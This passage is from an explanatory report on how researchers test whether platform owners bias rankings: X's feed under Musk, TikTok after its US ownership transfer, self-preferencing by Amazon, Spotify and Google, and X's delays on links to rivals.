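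The reanalysis pools all the days, but comparing Musk's reach in the feeds from 11 and 12 February with his reach afterwards could provide a sharper test. Participants could take part once in each of four rounds, so some people's feeds may exist from both before and after the change. A sudden rise in his reach among those people would be strong evidence that the boost caused much of the gain. If his reach had already doubled by 11 February, popularity or an earlier boost would be a better explanation.

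### Why the right-leaning gains disappeared

Right-leaning accounts as a group also appeared in algorithmic feeds more often than expected from the accounts that participants followed. The excess was 105% for Democrats, 31% for independents and 13% for Republicans. Left-leaning accounts appeared less often than expected for all three groups.

To find out why, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* fitted a regression to 2,667 accounts, each followed by at least three of the matched participants. In simplified form:

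change in people reached = a + b × (leaning) + c × (Musk's attention) + d × (verification) + e × (posting style) + …

"Musk's attention" means Musk replied to or reposted the account between buying Twitter in October 2022 and the end of the study. Posting style includes the shares of an account's posts that Google's Gemini model labelled as political and as stirring up conflict. With these factors in the regression, right-leaning accounts no longer did better than neutral ones.

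The gain disappeared because right-leaning accounts had more of the characteristics that went with greater reach. These figures follow from the counts in the paper:

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 671 | 1,408 | 588 |
| Received Musk's attention | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Average share of posts that stirred up conflict | 22% | 12% | 30% |
| Verified as a business or government body | 12% | 20% | 11% |

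Accounts that posted more conflict-related content gained reach, but less than accounts that had Musk's attention. Verified businesses and government bodies lost reach, which limited the neutral group's reach in particular. Paying for verification through Twitter Blue had no detectable effect, so right-wing users buying more subscriptions can't explain the result.

After all these adjustments, the regression explains the reach that right-leaning accounts gained compared with neutral ones, but not all of the reach that left-leaning accounts lost. Part of the remaining gap could be measurement error, because a regression cannot fully remove the effect of posting style when the labels are rough. Gemini's conflict labels achieved an F1 score of 0.7 when checked against 200 posts labelled by one of the researchers, where 1 would mean no missed cases or false alarms.

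The disappearance of the right's advantage has two possible explanations. The innocent one is that Twitter rewarded popularity and provocation, whatever an account's politics. Musk probably replied to accounts that appeared in his own feed, and many of those may already have been gaining reach. If so, his replies would have resulted from their success rather than caused it.

On the other reading, Musk's attention was one way the owner's influence reached other accounts. Staff had boosted Musk's posts, so a reply from him probably showed its recipient to a much larger audience than a reply from anyone else. Musk gave attention to right-leaning accounts four times as often as to left-leaning ones. Controlling for that attention would then hide part of the owner's effect, just as controlling for likes hid the boost in the invented regression. Posting style raises a similar doubt, because an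 owner might choose to reward provocation knowing which side posted more of it.

When Musk replies to a post, Twitter may display the original above his reply. The researchers excluded posts that appeared only this way, which ruled out one trivial mechanism. Musk's reposts could still have counted, but they made up only about 6% of the interactions. The effect was also concentrated, since 489 of the 588 right-leaning accounts never received Musk's attention.

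A researcher could choose between the readings by tracking accounts over time and comparing their reach before and after Musk's first reply, then doing the same for replies from someone with as many followers who didn't own the platform. If Musk's replies increased reach much more, including among users who followed neither of them, the second reading would be much better supported. For now, the reanalysis strengthens the evidence that the feed favoured Musk and weakens the claim that it favoured the right because of its politics.

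### When people argue with their feeds

A second paired-feed study gives a more detailed account of how engagement could produce a skew. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the For You and Following feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They matched the sample to national figures for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and concern for others, and a language model judged which of these values each post expressed.

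People on X mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the posts X amplified tended to conflict with those values. Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) reports that X amplified posts about tradition, security and following rules, and suppressed posts about caring for others and protecting nature. In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers write that the mismatch was more than four times larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

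The researchers attribute this to X learning too much from arguments. They recorded participants' activity on X over the following 24 hours. Likes and reposts generally matched people's values, but replies matched them less well, and Democrats' replies on average went slightly against them. If X treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts that make them angry. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions (Gault, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*). For replies to count as much as everything else combined, X would have to weight each one about 14 times as heavily as the average other interaction (93.2 ÷ 6.8). The researchers say that X does weight replies heavily.

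In Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), most of the engagement was with posts that people agreed with, although the study states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The mismatch appears in the replies.

This makes a conservative lean on X in autumn 2024 weaker evidence of owner direction, because Democrats' own arguments could have drawn more conservative posts into their feeds. Petrova adds that posts popular across the whole platform tended to fit Republican values better, which could also make an engagement-based system lean conservative.

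But the causation could run the other way, because people can only reply to posts they see. If X had pushed conservative posts at Democrats for some other reason, such as an order from its owner, Democrats would have had more of them to argue with, and the researchers would have found much the same pattern. Their article calls X's emphasis on replies "the smoking gun", which is too strong for a study that did not change anyone's feed. Ziv Epstein was more cautious with Gault, describing the work as observational and declining to speculate about why Democrats were affected more.

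Some evidence suggests that a user's own replies aren't necessary. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, the test accounts did not write replies, yet X showed the left-leaning ones over 22% more right-leaning content than their chronological feeds did. The model could have learned to do this from the replies of real users who resembled them, so a broader version of Epstein's explanation could still be right, but a feedback loop within each account can't fully explain the result.

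In August 2026, X published new ranking weights that made replies count for less, which makes it possible to test whether replies drive the mismatch. If they do, the mismatch should have shrunk after that date, most of all for Democrats who argue a lot. If it stayed the same, replies would be a less likely cause and owner direction a somewhat more plausible one, although other engagement signals could also be responsible. Researchers would need paired feeds from the same people before and after the change.

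## Testing whether the skew came with the owner

In 2020, Twitter's ranked feed already favoured the mainstream right in six of the seven countries that Huszár and colleagues studied. Anyone who blames Musk for X's rightward lean therefore has to show that the lean grew, or changed in kind, after he took over in October 2022. The earlier figures are an unusually good baseline because the control group in Twitter's own experiment included nearly 2 million daily active accounts.

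### Measuring the change

A researcher with both feeds from both periods could calculate:

change in skew = (ranked − chronological) after − (ranked − chronological) before

Each term might be the right-leaning share of the political posts in a feed. Subtracting the chronological feed's share removes much of the effect of changes in what users posted and whom they followed after the takeover.

The two best experiments on Twitter and X both found a lean to the right, but they measured different things, so comparing their results can't show whether the lean grew. Huszár and colleagues counted how many users saw politicians' posts. Gauthier and colleagues, who studied X in 2023, measured the share of conservative posts among the first 100 in a feed.

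Even with matching measures, the change would reflect much more than orders about ranking. *Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) reports that Musk fired Twitter's top executives and then half the staff. It also reports that the company let Trump and several far-right figures back on in November 2022, and that in 2023 it expanded its payments to popular creators and changed the recommender to show more out-of-network posts and more of Musk's posts. King's College London's *Study examines impact of billionaire's social media acquisition on political views* (2026) adds that paid accounts became more prominent, and Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site's politics* (2025) notes that X relaxed some of its content rules.

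Some of these changes were Musk's choices and probably helped the right. But a platform that announces a new rule and follows it isn't departing from its stated policy, so a skew that results from reinstating Trump is an effect of the owner's decision but not owner-directed bias.

Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* reports that the platform's users also changed, from more liberal before Musk bought Twitter to about evenly split now. Its author guesses that Musk is not tilting the algorithm but admits that the evidence is scant. A change of audience can shift a ranked feed even if the algorithm stays the same. When liberals leave, liberal posts get fewer likes, and a model that ranks by predicted engagement will show those posts less often. Subtracting the chronological feed from the ranked one does not remove this effect, because it operates only through the ranking.

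Someone with access to the company's systems could separate the two by running an archived copy of the old ranking system on recent posts. Here is an invented example, showing the right-leaning share of political posts in the ranked feed:

| | Users and posts from 2022 | Users and posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranking system | 50% | 58% |
| New ranking system | 51% | 60% |

Outsiders would see only the rise from 50% to 60%. The other two figures show that 8 of those 10 points would have appeared under the old system. The new system accounts for at most the remaining 2 points, and part of that might come from retraining the model on the reactions of a more conservative audience. A regulator could check this by retraining the old code on the new data. But X may not have kept a working copy of the old system, and a legal order to preserve one would have to arrive before a takeover closes.

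### A randomised experiment on X in 2023

Researchers without access to those systems can still establish how the current feed affects people. Gauthier and colleagues did this without X's cooperation by paying users to select a randomly assigned feed, either For You or chronological, in their own settings. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey after an average of seven weeks.

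About three-quarters had been using the For You feed beforehand, so the study contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, it compares those who switched to the For You feed with those who stayed. Among the other 3,759, it compares those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching on | 95% confidence interval | Switching off |
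|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Has a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | −7.4 | −13.0 to −1.8 | +0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

Several of the intervals for switching the algorithm on only just exclude zero, which would be worrying if the researchers had picked these outcomes from a long list. They guarded against that by combining all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample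 was too small to compare these groups reliably. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects, and the estimate for the combined index was only 0.02 standard deviations. Meta's 2020 election experiments had also found that moving people to a chronological feed did not change their attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by saying that the algorithm shows people conservative activists, and those who follow some of these accounts keep seeing their posts after switching it off. Alternatively, the two groups may have differed from the start, because For You is the default and everyone on the chronological feed had chosen to switch to it. Reweighting the sample to balance age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that they could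 not measure traits such as a desire for control.

Gauthier and colleagues also measured how much the algorithm changes the chronological feed, which paired-feed studies use as their baseline. Among the few participants who let a browser extension record their feeds at the end, switching the algorithm on raised the number of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed by 60%.

### Why the experiment cannot identify the owner's intention

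The experiment assigned users to feeds at random, so the shift in attitudes is an effect of the feed. It doesn't show why X built the feed that way. To find that out, a researcher would need to compare it with a version of X in 2023 that had a different owner. The timing doesn't show the reason either, since the experiment ended about ten months before Musk endorsed Trump.

The extension's recordings contain some clues. They cover 268,532 posts from each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, as one would expect from engagement ranking. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common there than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts 1.0 point more common. The changes for news outlets and political activists are more revealing:

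| Source of posts | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets, chronological feed | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| News outlets, ranked feed | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Political activists, chronological feed | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| Political activists, ranked feed | 16.1% | 11.0% |

The ranked feed cut left-leaning and right-leaning outlets by similar proportions, 56% and 59%. But participants' feeds had more than twice as much left-leaning news to begin with, so the left lost 4.8 points and the right only 1.9. That difference of about 3 points is larger than the gap between the gains of conservative and liberal posts. Activists on both sides gained about the same number of points. The comparison is rough because the labels for posts and accounts don't match exactly, but it suggests that most of the rightward skew could have come from showing less news of every kind.

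An owner who resented the press could have ordered that. Part of the drop could also come from the baseline, since outlets that post frequently take up much of a chronological feed. Comparing them with equally prolific activists would help distinguish these explanations. The overall lean is poor evidence that Musk favoured one party's posts in 2023. The boost that February is much stronger evidence that he favoured his own.

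### Whether users' opinions moved towards Musk's

Serlin and Yorgason looked for an answer in users' opinions. If Musk reshaped Twitter to suit his own politics, its users might have moved towards his views in particular, including those most Republicans disagree with.

They used surveys that the Pew Research Center gave to the same Americans from January 2020 to September 2024. For 8,362 people, they knew how often each had used Twitter in May 2021. They took 145 questions on social and political issues that Pew had asked both before and after the takeover, and compared the change in daily users' answers with the change in everyone else's:

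answer = b × (daily user in 2021 × after takeover) + (person's usual answer to that question) + (average answer in that survey) + error

The coefficient b, the extra movement among daily users, was 0.036 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.06. That is about a third of the gap between men and women before the takeover. The study defines users by what they did in 2021, so liberals leaving Twitter could not have produced the result merely by changing who counted as a user.

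The main worry is that some other event after October 2022 shifted the opinions of the kind of people who use Twitter. Serlin and Yorgason found no clear rightward trend among daily users before the takeover. Their estimate barely changed when they compared people of the same age group, sex, race, education and party. People who used other social networks but not Twitter every day showed little or no shift. A separate election survey of 2,171 people found somewhat larger effects. These results make it fairly likely that the changes at Twitter shifted opinion by a small amount.

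It is harder to say that opinion moved towards Musk. This is how the results for each topic compare with the positions that Serlin and Yorgason attribute to him:

| Topic | Musk's position | Movement among daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Opposes diversity programmes | To the right, among the largest |
| Fairness of the economy | Describes himself as libertarian | To the right, among the largest |
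| War in Ukraine | Early support for a settlement favourable to Russia | To the right |
| Climate | Has supported green policies | Little |
| Abortion | Opposed efforts to restrict it | None |
| Same-sex relationships | Has boasted of Tesla's support for gay staff | None |
| Immigration | Favours it for skilled workers | None |

On race, the economy and Ukraine, Musk's position is close to that of many other conservatives on the platform. Any increase in conservative posts would cause movement on those topics, whoever owned the company. Of the 145 questions, only those on climate, abortion, same-sex relationships and immigration can be used to distinguish Musk's influence from a general shift to the right.

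Immigration is a poor fit because the paper's evidence for Musk's support comes from Trump's second term, which began after the surveys had ended. In 2024 Musk was campaigning for a candidate who promised mass deportations, so a shift to the right on immigration would also have looked like Musk's influence. Gauthier and colleagues also counted immigration among the Republican priorities that gained importance for people who switched X's algorithm on, but people can come to see an issue as more important without changing their opinion of it.

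A simpler possible explanation for the other three topics is that people argued less about them on Twitter or had firmer opinions about them. Researchers could check by counting how often each topic appeared in users' feeds. If climate posts were as common as posts about race and equally conservative, but only opinions on race moved, the feed's content would not explain the difference. Musk's views would not explain it either, because an owner who leaves conservative climate posts in the feed isn't using it to promote his own view of climate.

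A stricter test would start with Musk's public statements from before October 2022. People who had not seen the survey results would score his position on each of the 145 questions, and the typical Republican position too. The researcher would then estimate:

movement on a question = a + m × (Musk's position) + r × (Republican position)

An m clearly above zero would mean that users moved towards Musk even after allowing for a general move towards the Republicans. It would not show that anyone had changed the ranking, because Musk has more followers than anyone else on X, and people may have read his posts and agreed with them.

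### TikTok under new owners

Musk's changes reached Twitter's users everywhere, so no country could serve as a comparison. TikTok's transfer allows a comparison between countries because it covered only the American service, which a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 22 January 2026. Tech Policy Press' *US Power Play Over TikTok Did Nothing to Protect Americans* reports that the new company's main investors are the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investor from the United Arab Emirates, with 15% each. ByteDance keeps 19.9%.

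ByteDance also still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture. The venture says it will retrain the algorithm on American users' data (Reason, 2026). According to its announcement, reproduced by Silver Lake, it has the final say on moderation in the US. An American feed may therefore reflect decisions by two sets of owners with different interests. In May, Senator Markey's office (2026) raised the possibility that ByteDance could send the venture a malicious change to the algorithm disguised as an urgent security update.

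Within days, users complained that TikTok was blocking or hiding videos critical of Trump and of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and stopping them from writing "Epstein" in private messages. Many suspected the new investors of trying to please the president. The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026) reports that the office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said it had independently confirmed cases of suppression but gave no details. Newsom announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at an American data centre. According to the Free Speech Center, the failure had slowed uploads and caused some creators to see zero views on videos that people had watched.

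These two explanations make different predictions. A power failure should affect posts about recipes as badly as posts about politics, and the effect should have started when the power went out. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), by Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven colleagues, tested both by tracking public posts from 1 to 29 January. Posts mentioning "ice", "trump" or "epstein" fell almost to zero on 25 January, and so did posts mentioning "recipe" or "oscar". Posting about ICE, and about Renee Good and Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis that month, recovered about 24 hours later. There was no similar drop on 22 January, when the owners changed.

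This is good evidence that the collapse on 25 January was a technical failure. It is much weaker evidence against selective suppression, because a keyword count combines posts that support the president with posts that criticize him. Suppose half the posts mentioning Trump are critical and TikTok secretly removes a tenth of those. The total would fall by 5%, which is less than it changes on an ordinary day, so the drop would not stand out on a chart. Guinaudeau and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that they could not see private messages or test what appeared in individual For You feeds.

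Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, separated accounts by political side. They recorded the public counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April 2026. They found no significant difference in views per follower between 17 pro-Trump and 14 anti-Trump accounts, or between 13 pro-Israel and 12 pro-Palestinian accounts. Too few accounts posted about ICE to draw any conclusions on that topic.

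Ibrahim and Girmay's most useful result is that treating every hourly reading as a separate observation can make chance differences look significant. When they analyzed the readings this way, the usual test gave odds against chance of more than 10^140 to 1 for the difference between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian accounts. But hourly readings of one video, like posts from one test account, closely resemble each other, so the 173,050 readings on these topics held about as much information as 960 videos from a few dozen accounts. When they shuffled the political labels at random, the hourly test still gave a significant difference 95% of the time. Anyone who monitors TikTok for suppression by collecting hourly view counts could easily make the same mistake.

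However, the study doesn't rule out bias under the new owners. It covers so few accounts that pro-Trump accounts could have more reach than anti-Trump ones in about three-quarters of pairings and the result would still be within its margin of error. TikTok's public counts are also global, while the venture controls only the American feed. If half of a video's viewers are American and the venture cuts its American reach by 30%, the public count falls by only 15%.

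Anti-Trump videos also drew more likes, shares and saves per view. Ibrahim and Girmay see this as a sign of a more enthusiastic audience. But a feed that rewards engagement would normally give such videos more views, and they did not get more, so a mild penalty is possible. The recordings began ten weeks after the transfer, so they cannot show whether anything changed at that point. Even a clear Republican advantage in April would have proved little, since researchers using test accounts had found one in 2024, when ByteDance was in charge.

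### Comparing American feeds with British ones

ByteDance still runs TikTok in Britain, so British feeds can help show what would have happened without the transfer. Suppose researchers had run matched test accounts in the United States and Britain for a month before and a month after 22 January, leaving out the days of the power failure, and counted videos critical of Trump per 1,000 videos shown. The numbers are invented.

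| | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
| Britain | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |

Dividing 0.70 by 0.90 gives 0.78, a fall of 22% in the US relative to Britain. The researchers would then repeat the calculation for videos critical of leading Democrats. If those had also fallen by 22%, the venture might be showing Americans less political criticism of all kinds. If they had not, the change would have favoured the president, whom users accused the new owners of courting.

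A fall of the same size in both countries would suggest that the venture was not the cause, because it has no control over British feeds. People might have lost interest in the subject, or ByteDance might have changed the algorithm everywhere. The design therefore also helps to distinguish the effects of the two sets of owners.

American news is the biggest threat to this comparison. Even without new owners, Americans would have posted and watched far more about the Minneapolis shootings than Britons. Researchers could reduce the problem by taking each American video that reaches both countries and dividing its appearances in the US accounts by its appearances in the British ones. The video is identical in both places, so its quality cannot explain a change in that ratio. If the ratio fell after the transfer for videos critical of Trump, but not for equally popular videos praising him or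 about football, a difference in treatment would be a strong explanation.

The study would have to be large. If each account watched 1,000 videos in each period, and videos in the same feed resembled one another as much as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.05), 100 accounts per country would give a 95% range of about 0.44 to 1.37 around the estimate of 0.78, which includes no change. With 1,000 accounts per country, the range would narrow to about 0.65 to 0.93. Keeping the same accounts throughout would narrow it further, because differences between accounts would partly cancel out.

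The date of the transfer may also be the wrong one to test, because retraining a recommender takes time and the venture could have introduced its own version weeks or months after the deal closed. Researchers should compare the countries month by month and check that their feeds were changing in parallel before January. They should also check whether a rule in TikTok's new American terms explains any change.

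Researchers can no longer use test accounts to measure what TikTok showed people in January, but some users' viewing histories may still go back that far, since the longest TikTok exports that Karnam and colleagues found covered about 15 months. If TikTok's limits stay the same, then in April 2027 even exports of that length will stop covering the weeks before the transfer.

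## Testing for favour to the owner's products and harm to rivals

Researchers have to argue about which posts help the owner on X and TikTok, but they can usually identify the owner's items on a shopping site that sells its own brand alongside other companies' products. Economists call it self-preferencing when a platform favours its own products or services. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 competition law separate from the DSA, forbids the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, from doing this in their rankings. Regulators therefore need a way to measure it, and economists have two main tests.

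### Comparing positions and comparing sales

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, model a shop that scores every product and lists the highest scores first. In simplified form:

score = a × log(price) + b × appeal + c × (owner's product)

Appeal is how much shoppers would want the product regardless of its position. A shop can reasonably give weight to both price and appeal, since more expensive products bring sellers more revenue and appealing ones please shoppers. The last term equals 1 for the owner's products and 0 for the rest, so c measures favouritism. If c is above zero, some of the owner's products displace others that would have served shoppers and sellers better.

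The conditional rank test tries to estimate c, the favour given to the owner's products, from data outsiders can see. Researchers regress each product's position on its price, star rating, delivery speed and similar features, plus an indicator for the owner's products. If the owner's products rank five places above otherwise similar ones, the estimate of favour is five places. But shoppers may prefer the owner's products for a reason missing from the data, such as a trusted name, and that preference would then justify part of the five-place gap.

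The outcome test compares how well products sell once the platform has placed them, so testers don't have to list every reason for a ranking. Suppose that 6% of the shoppers who see an independent product in fifth position buy it, but only 4% of those who see one of the owner's products there. If the platform ranked purely by expected sales, products in the same position should sell about equally well. An independent product that only 4% of shoppers would buy in fifth position presumably ends up lower, say in ninth. The owner's products therefore seem to have gained four places, which suggests that the platform holds them to a lower standard.

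Price could also explain the gap. A shop that ranks by revenue would rank a $30 product that 4% of viewers buy equally with a $20 product that 6% buy, because each brings in $1.20 per viewer. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore hold price constant. They also have to assume that a better position raises sales by the same proportion for both kinds of product.

Averages can mislead even when prices are identical. Suppose the researcher knows only which products reached the first page, and three of each kind did. The percentages are invented conversion rates.

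| | Owner's products | Average | Independent products | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar for everyone (3%) | 3%, 4%, 5% | 4% | 3%, 6%, 9% | 6% |
| Lower bar for the owner (2% against 4%) | 2%, 6%, 10% | 6% | 4%, 6%, 8% | 6% |

The shop treats all brands alike in the first row, and the averages differ only because the independent brands include a bestseller. In the second row the shop favours its own products, but the averages don't show it. Only borderline products reveal where the bar is, so the test should compare those. Comparing products in the same position reduces the problem, but it persists in first place, because a product can rank first by a wide margin or a narrow one.

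Reimers and Waldfogel tried both tests on simulated shops whose bias they had set themselves. The outcome test gave the right answer 98% of the time and the conditional rank test 78%. When a shop had no bias, the conditional test correctly found none only 13% of the time. The simulation was bound to put that test at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave products a selling point that was visible to the shop but missing from the test's data. The results therefore show how badly the test can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

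Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, also favours outcome measures when researchers can estimate what would have happened under a different ranking. The best data for this come from platforms that shuffle their results. Expedia, the travel site, once released data on 121,545 searches that showed hotels in random order, so researchers could measure the effect of position alone. Few platforms publish similar data.

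### Amazon's own brands

Amazon stated in its March 2024 DMA compliance report that its ranking models "do not differentiate" between its own products and those of other companies, which gives researchers an unusually clear policy to test.

The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) examined 3,492 popular searches that returned at least one Amazon brand or Amazon-exclusive product on the first page. These products made up 5.8% of the listings but took the top spot in 19.5% of the searches. Competing brands made up 76.9% of the listings and took the top spot in 20.8% of the searches. Amazon had sold most of the remaining top spots to advertisers. The analysis did not account for price. Amazon replied that it does not favour its brands, and that listings marked "featured from our brands" are "merchandising placements", not search results. Those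 listings accounted for 83.9% of the Amazon products in the top spot. Amazon mainly disputed what to call the placements, rather than whether it gave them to its own products. Shoppers saw them in the same grid as other listings.

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record 3,019 real searches by 184 American shoppers. Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 places higher than other products in the same search. After the researchers adjusted for price, ratings, delivery and relevance to the search, the advantage was 3.8 places, compared with 6.6 for products whose sellers had paid for promotion. They caution that they could not see click and purchase rates, which might justify the higher positions. But they also adjusted for the number of reviews, which past promotion would have increased, so the 3.8-place estimate may leave out part of the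 favour.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no favouritism in more than a million daily observations from Amazon's German, French and British sites. Several companies often sell the same product on Amazon, which picks one as the default seller and changes its choice over time. In a particularly good design, the researchers checked whether a product became more visible in search when Amazon itself was the default seller. It did in only one of eight samples, by 4.9%. In a separate comparison, Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible than close substitutes from other companies.

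The two findings may disagree less than they seem to. Jürgensmeier and Skiera counted only unpaid results, and Amazon's code tagged the "featured from our brands" listings as sponsored, so their data may leave out the placements that produced most of The Markup's result. They also adjusted for sales rank, which depends partly on how visible a product is.

A sudden change in ranking can help distinguish favouritism from a brand's unmeasured appeal to shoppers. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, ran 100 common searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites from mid-2023 to March 2024. Until the end of October 2023, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places better than their price, ratings and similar features predicted, a larger advantage than any of 142 other popular brands had. The advantage then fell abruptly to about 20 places, while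 the other brands stayed where they were. The EU had named Amazon a gatekeeper in September. A brand's appeal rarely changes in a week, so the drop is better evidence of favouritism than the original 30-place advantage.

This evidence is still not conclusive. The same product in the same search fell only about two places. Most of the change came from which Amazon products appeared at all, and Amazon might have withdrawn some well-placed products from sale. The change also occurred outside the EU. The US Federal Trade Commission had sued Amazon that same September, alleging among other things that it biased search results towards its own products, so the DMA may not have been the only cause.

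Reimers and Waldfogel ran both tests on another part of Amazon, the Kindle Daily Deal, a ranked list of about 50 discounted ebooks. Amazon's own titles had an average position of 17.5 and other publishers' titles 26.5, although Amazon's sold less than half as many copies. In the conditional test, Amazon's books ranked 24% closer to the top than their features warranted. In the outcome test, they sold 50% fewer copies than other books in the same position. The researchers estimate that an unbiased list would have put Amazon's titles at position 41 on average. The agreement between two different tests is fairly strong evidence, but the sales figures are an outside firm's estimates. They may not separate purchases from loans under Amazon's subscription service, which covers nearly all of its own titles and only some of the others.

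### Spotify's playlists and Google's shopping results

The two tests give opposite results for Spotify. Spotify doesn't make music, but the major record labels have owned substantial stakes in it and could gain from favourable placement. Reimers and Waldfogel examined the top 20 songs on Spotify's New Music Friday playlists in 26 countries in 2017, using data that Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel had collected for an earlier outcome test. Major-label songs ranked 1.2 places higher than predicted from the artist's past streams and the song's sound, which suggests favour. But they drew 44% more streams than independent songs in the same position, which suggests that Spotify had ranked them too low.

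Hidden appeal could reconcile the results. If major labels promote their songs better, those songs will attract more listeners than their recorded features predict, and Spotify may have only partly allowed for this. But a label's advertising may peak after the playlist appears, in which case the streams used in the outcome test partly measure the advertising. The researchers could also see streams only for songs that entered a country's top 200, so they had to assign the lowest figure they had observed to the rest, nearly two-thirds of the listings. The evidence doesn't support a claim that Spotify favoured its investors.

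In Google's case, regulators have relied more on how the page looks. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for disadvantaging rival comparison-shopping sites in its search results. Google has told a tribunal that the changes it made in response ended the abuse, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, maintained in its 2025 compliance report that the measures it took in March 2024 already met the requirements of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The European Commission disagreed, and on 23 July 2026 it fined Google another €460 million, this time under the DMA. In *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which also covers a separate fine over Google's app store, the Commission explains that Google shows its own services at the top of the page or with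 richer images and filters, and doesn't give similar services the same prominence. Google designed this layout, so there is no need to infer the owner's choice from sales data. The full decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers shopping as well as flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games.

The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, with further penalties of up to 5% of worldwide turnover if it did not. The order to change the page probably matters more than the fine, which Rijo (2026) calculates in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* at 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover. Google had already begun testing new layouts, and the Commission called those for shopping, hotels and flights "substantial progress". The finding does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its results, though Google and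 the Commission are discussing them. Google can appeal, and Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reports that competitors are preparing claims for damages.

### The delay on X's links

Unlike all these tests, timing a link requires no assumption about what shoppers or listeners wanted. When someone posts a web address on X, the company replaces it with a short one on t.co, a domain it controls. Anyone who clicks the link goes first to X's server, which redirects them to the destination. Outsiders can time this redirect with a simple program.

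On 15 August 2023, a user of the forum Hacker News noticed that some links on X were slow, according to Silicon Republic's *X reportedly delays links to sites Elon Musk dislikes* (2023). The Washington Post ran its own tests and found delays of about five seconds for links to the New York Times, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack. These sites were a mix of X's competitors and news organisations that Musk had criticised. The Washington Times (2023) reported little or no delay for links to Fox News, the Washington Post and Mastodon. Mastodon also competes with X, so the delay did not affect every rival.

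X removed the delay for the news sites on the afternoon the Post published its story. According to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, X confirmed the removal to Reuters but did not explain it. The next day, the report's writer still found delays of three to five seconds on links to Substack, Bluesky and Meta's platforms.

A month later, The Markup's *Twitter Is Still Throttling Competitors' Links* (2023) measured the remaining delay more carefully. Its reporters listed 20 domains that X seemed likely to target and added others at random from a pool of 1,924. They found posts linking to each domain, then requested the t.co links every hour for four days from computers in New York, Detroit and Los Angeles. They timed each request until X's server returned the full address, so the measurement excluded the time the destination page took to load.

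| Links to | Average time to redirect |
|---|---|
| Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack | 2,544 milliseconds |
| 59 other domains | 39 milliseconds |

Links to the four rivals took 65 times as long. Congestion can't explain this, because the delay was the same at all hours and in all three cities. Slow destination sites can't explain it either, since the same links took less than 50 milliseconds through Bitly, a separate link-shortening service. A security check could explain the delay only if X applied it to Instagram and Substack but not to 59 other domains, and dropped it for the New York Times on the day the story came out.

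The Markup's test is some of the best outside evidence that someone at X chose to disadvantage its owner's rivals. The skew is very large, anyone could have repeated the test, and the innocent explanations are unconvincing. The test doesn't show who drew up the list or whether Musk asked for it. To call this owner-directed bias in the full sense, a researcher would also have to identify the published policy that X departed from. X did not respond to The Markup's request for comment.

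### Applying the methods to political content

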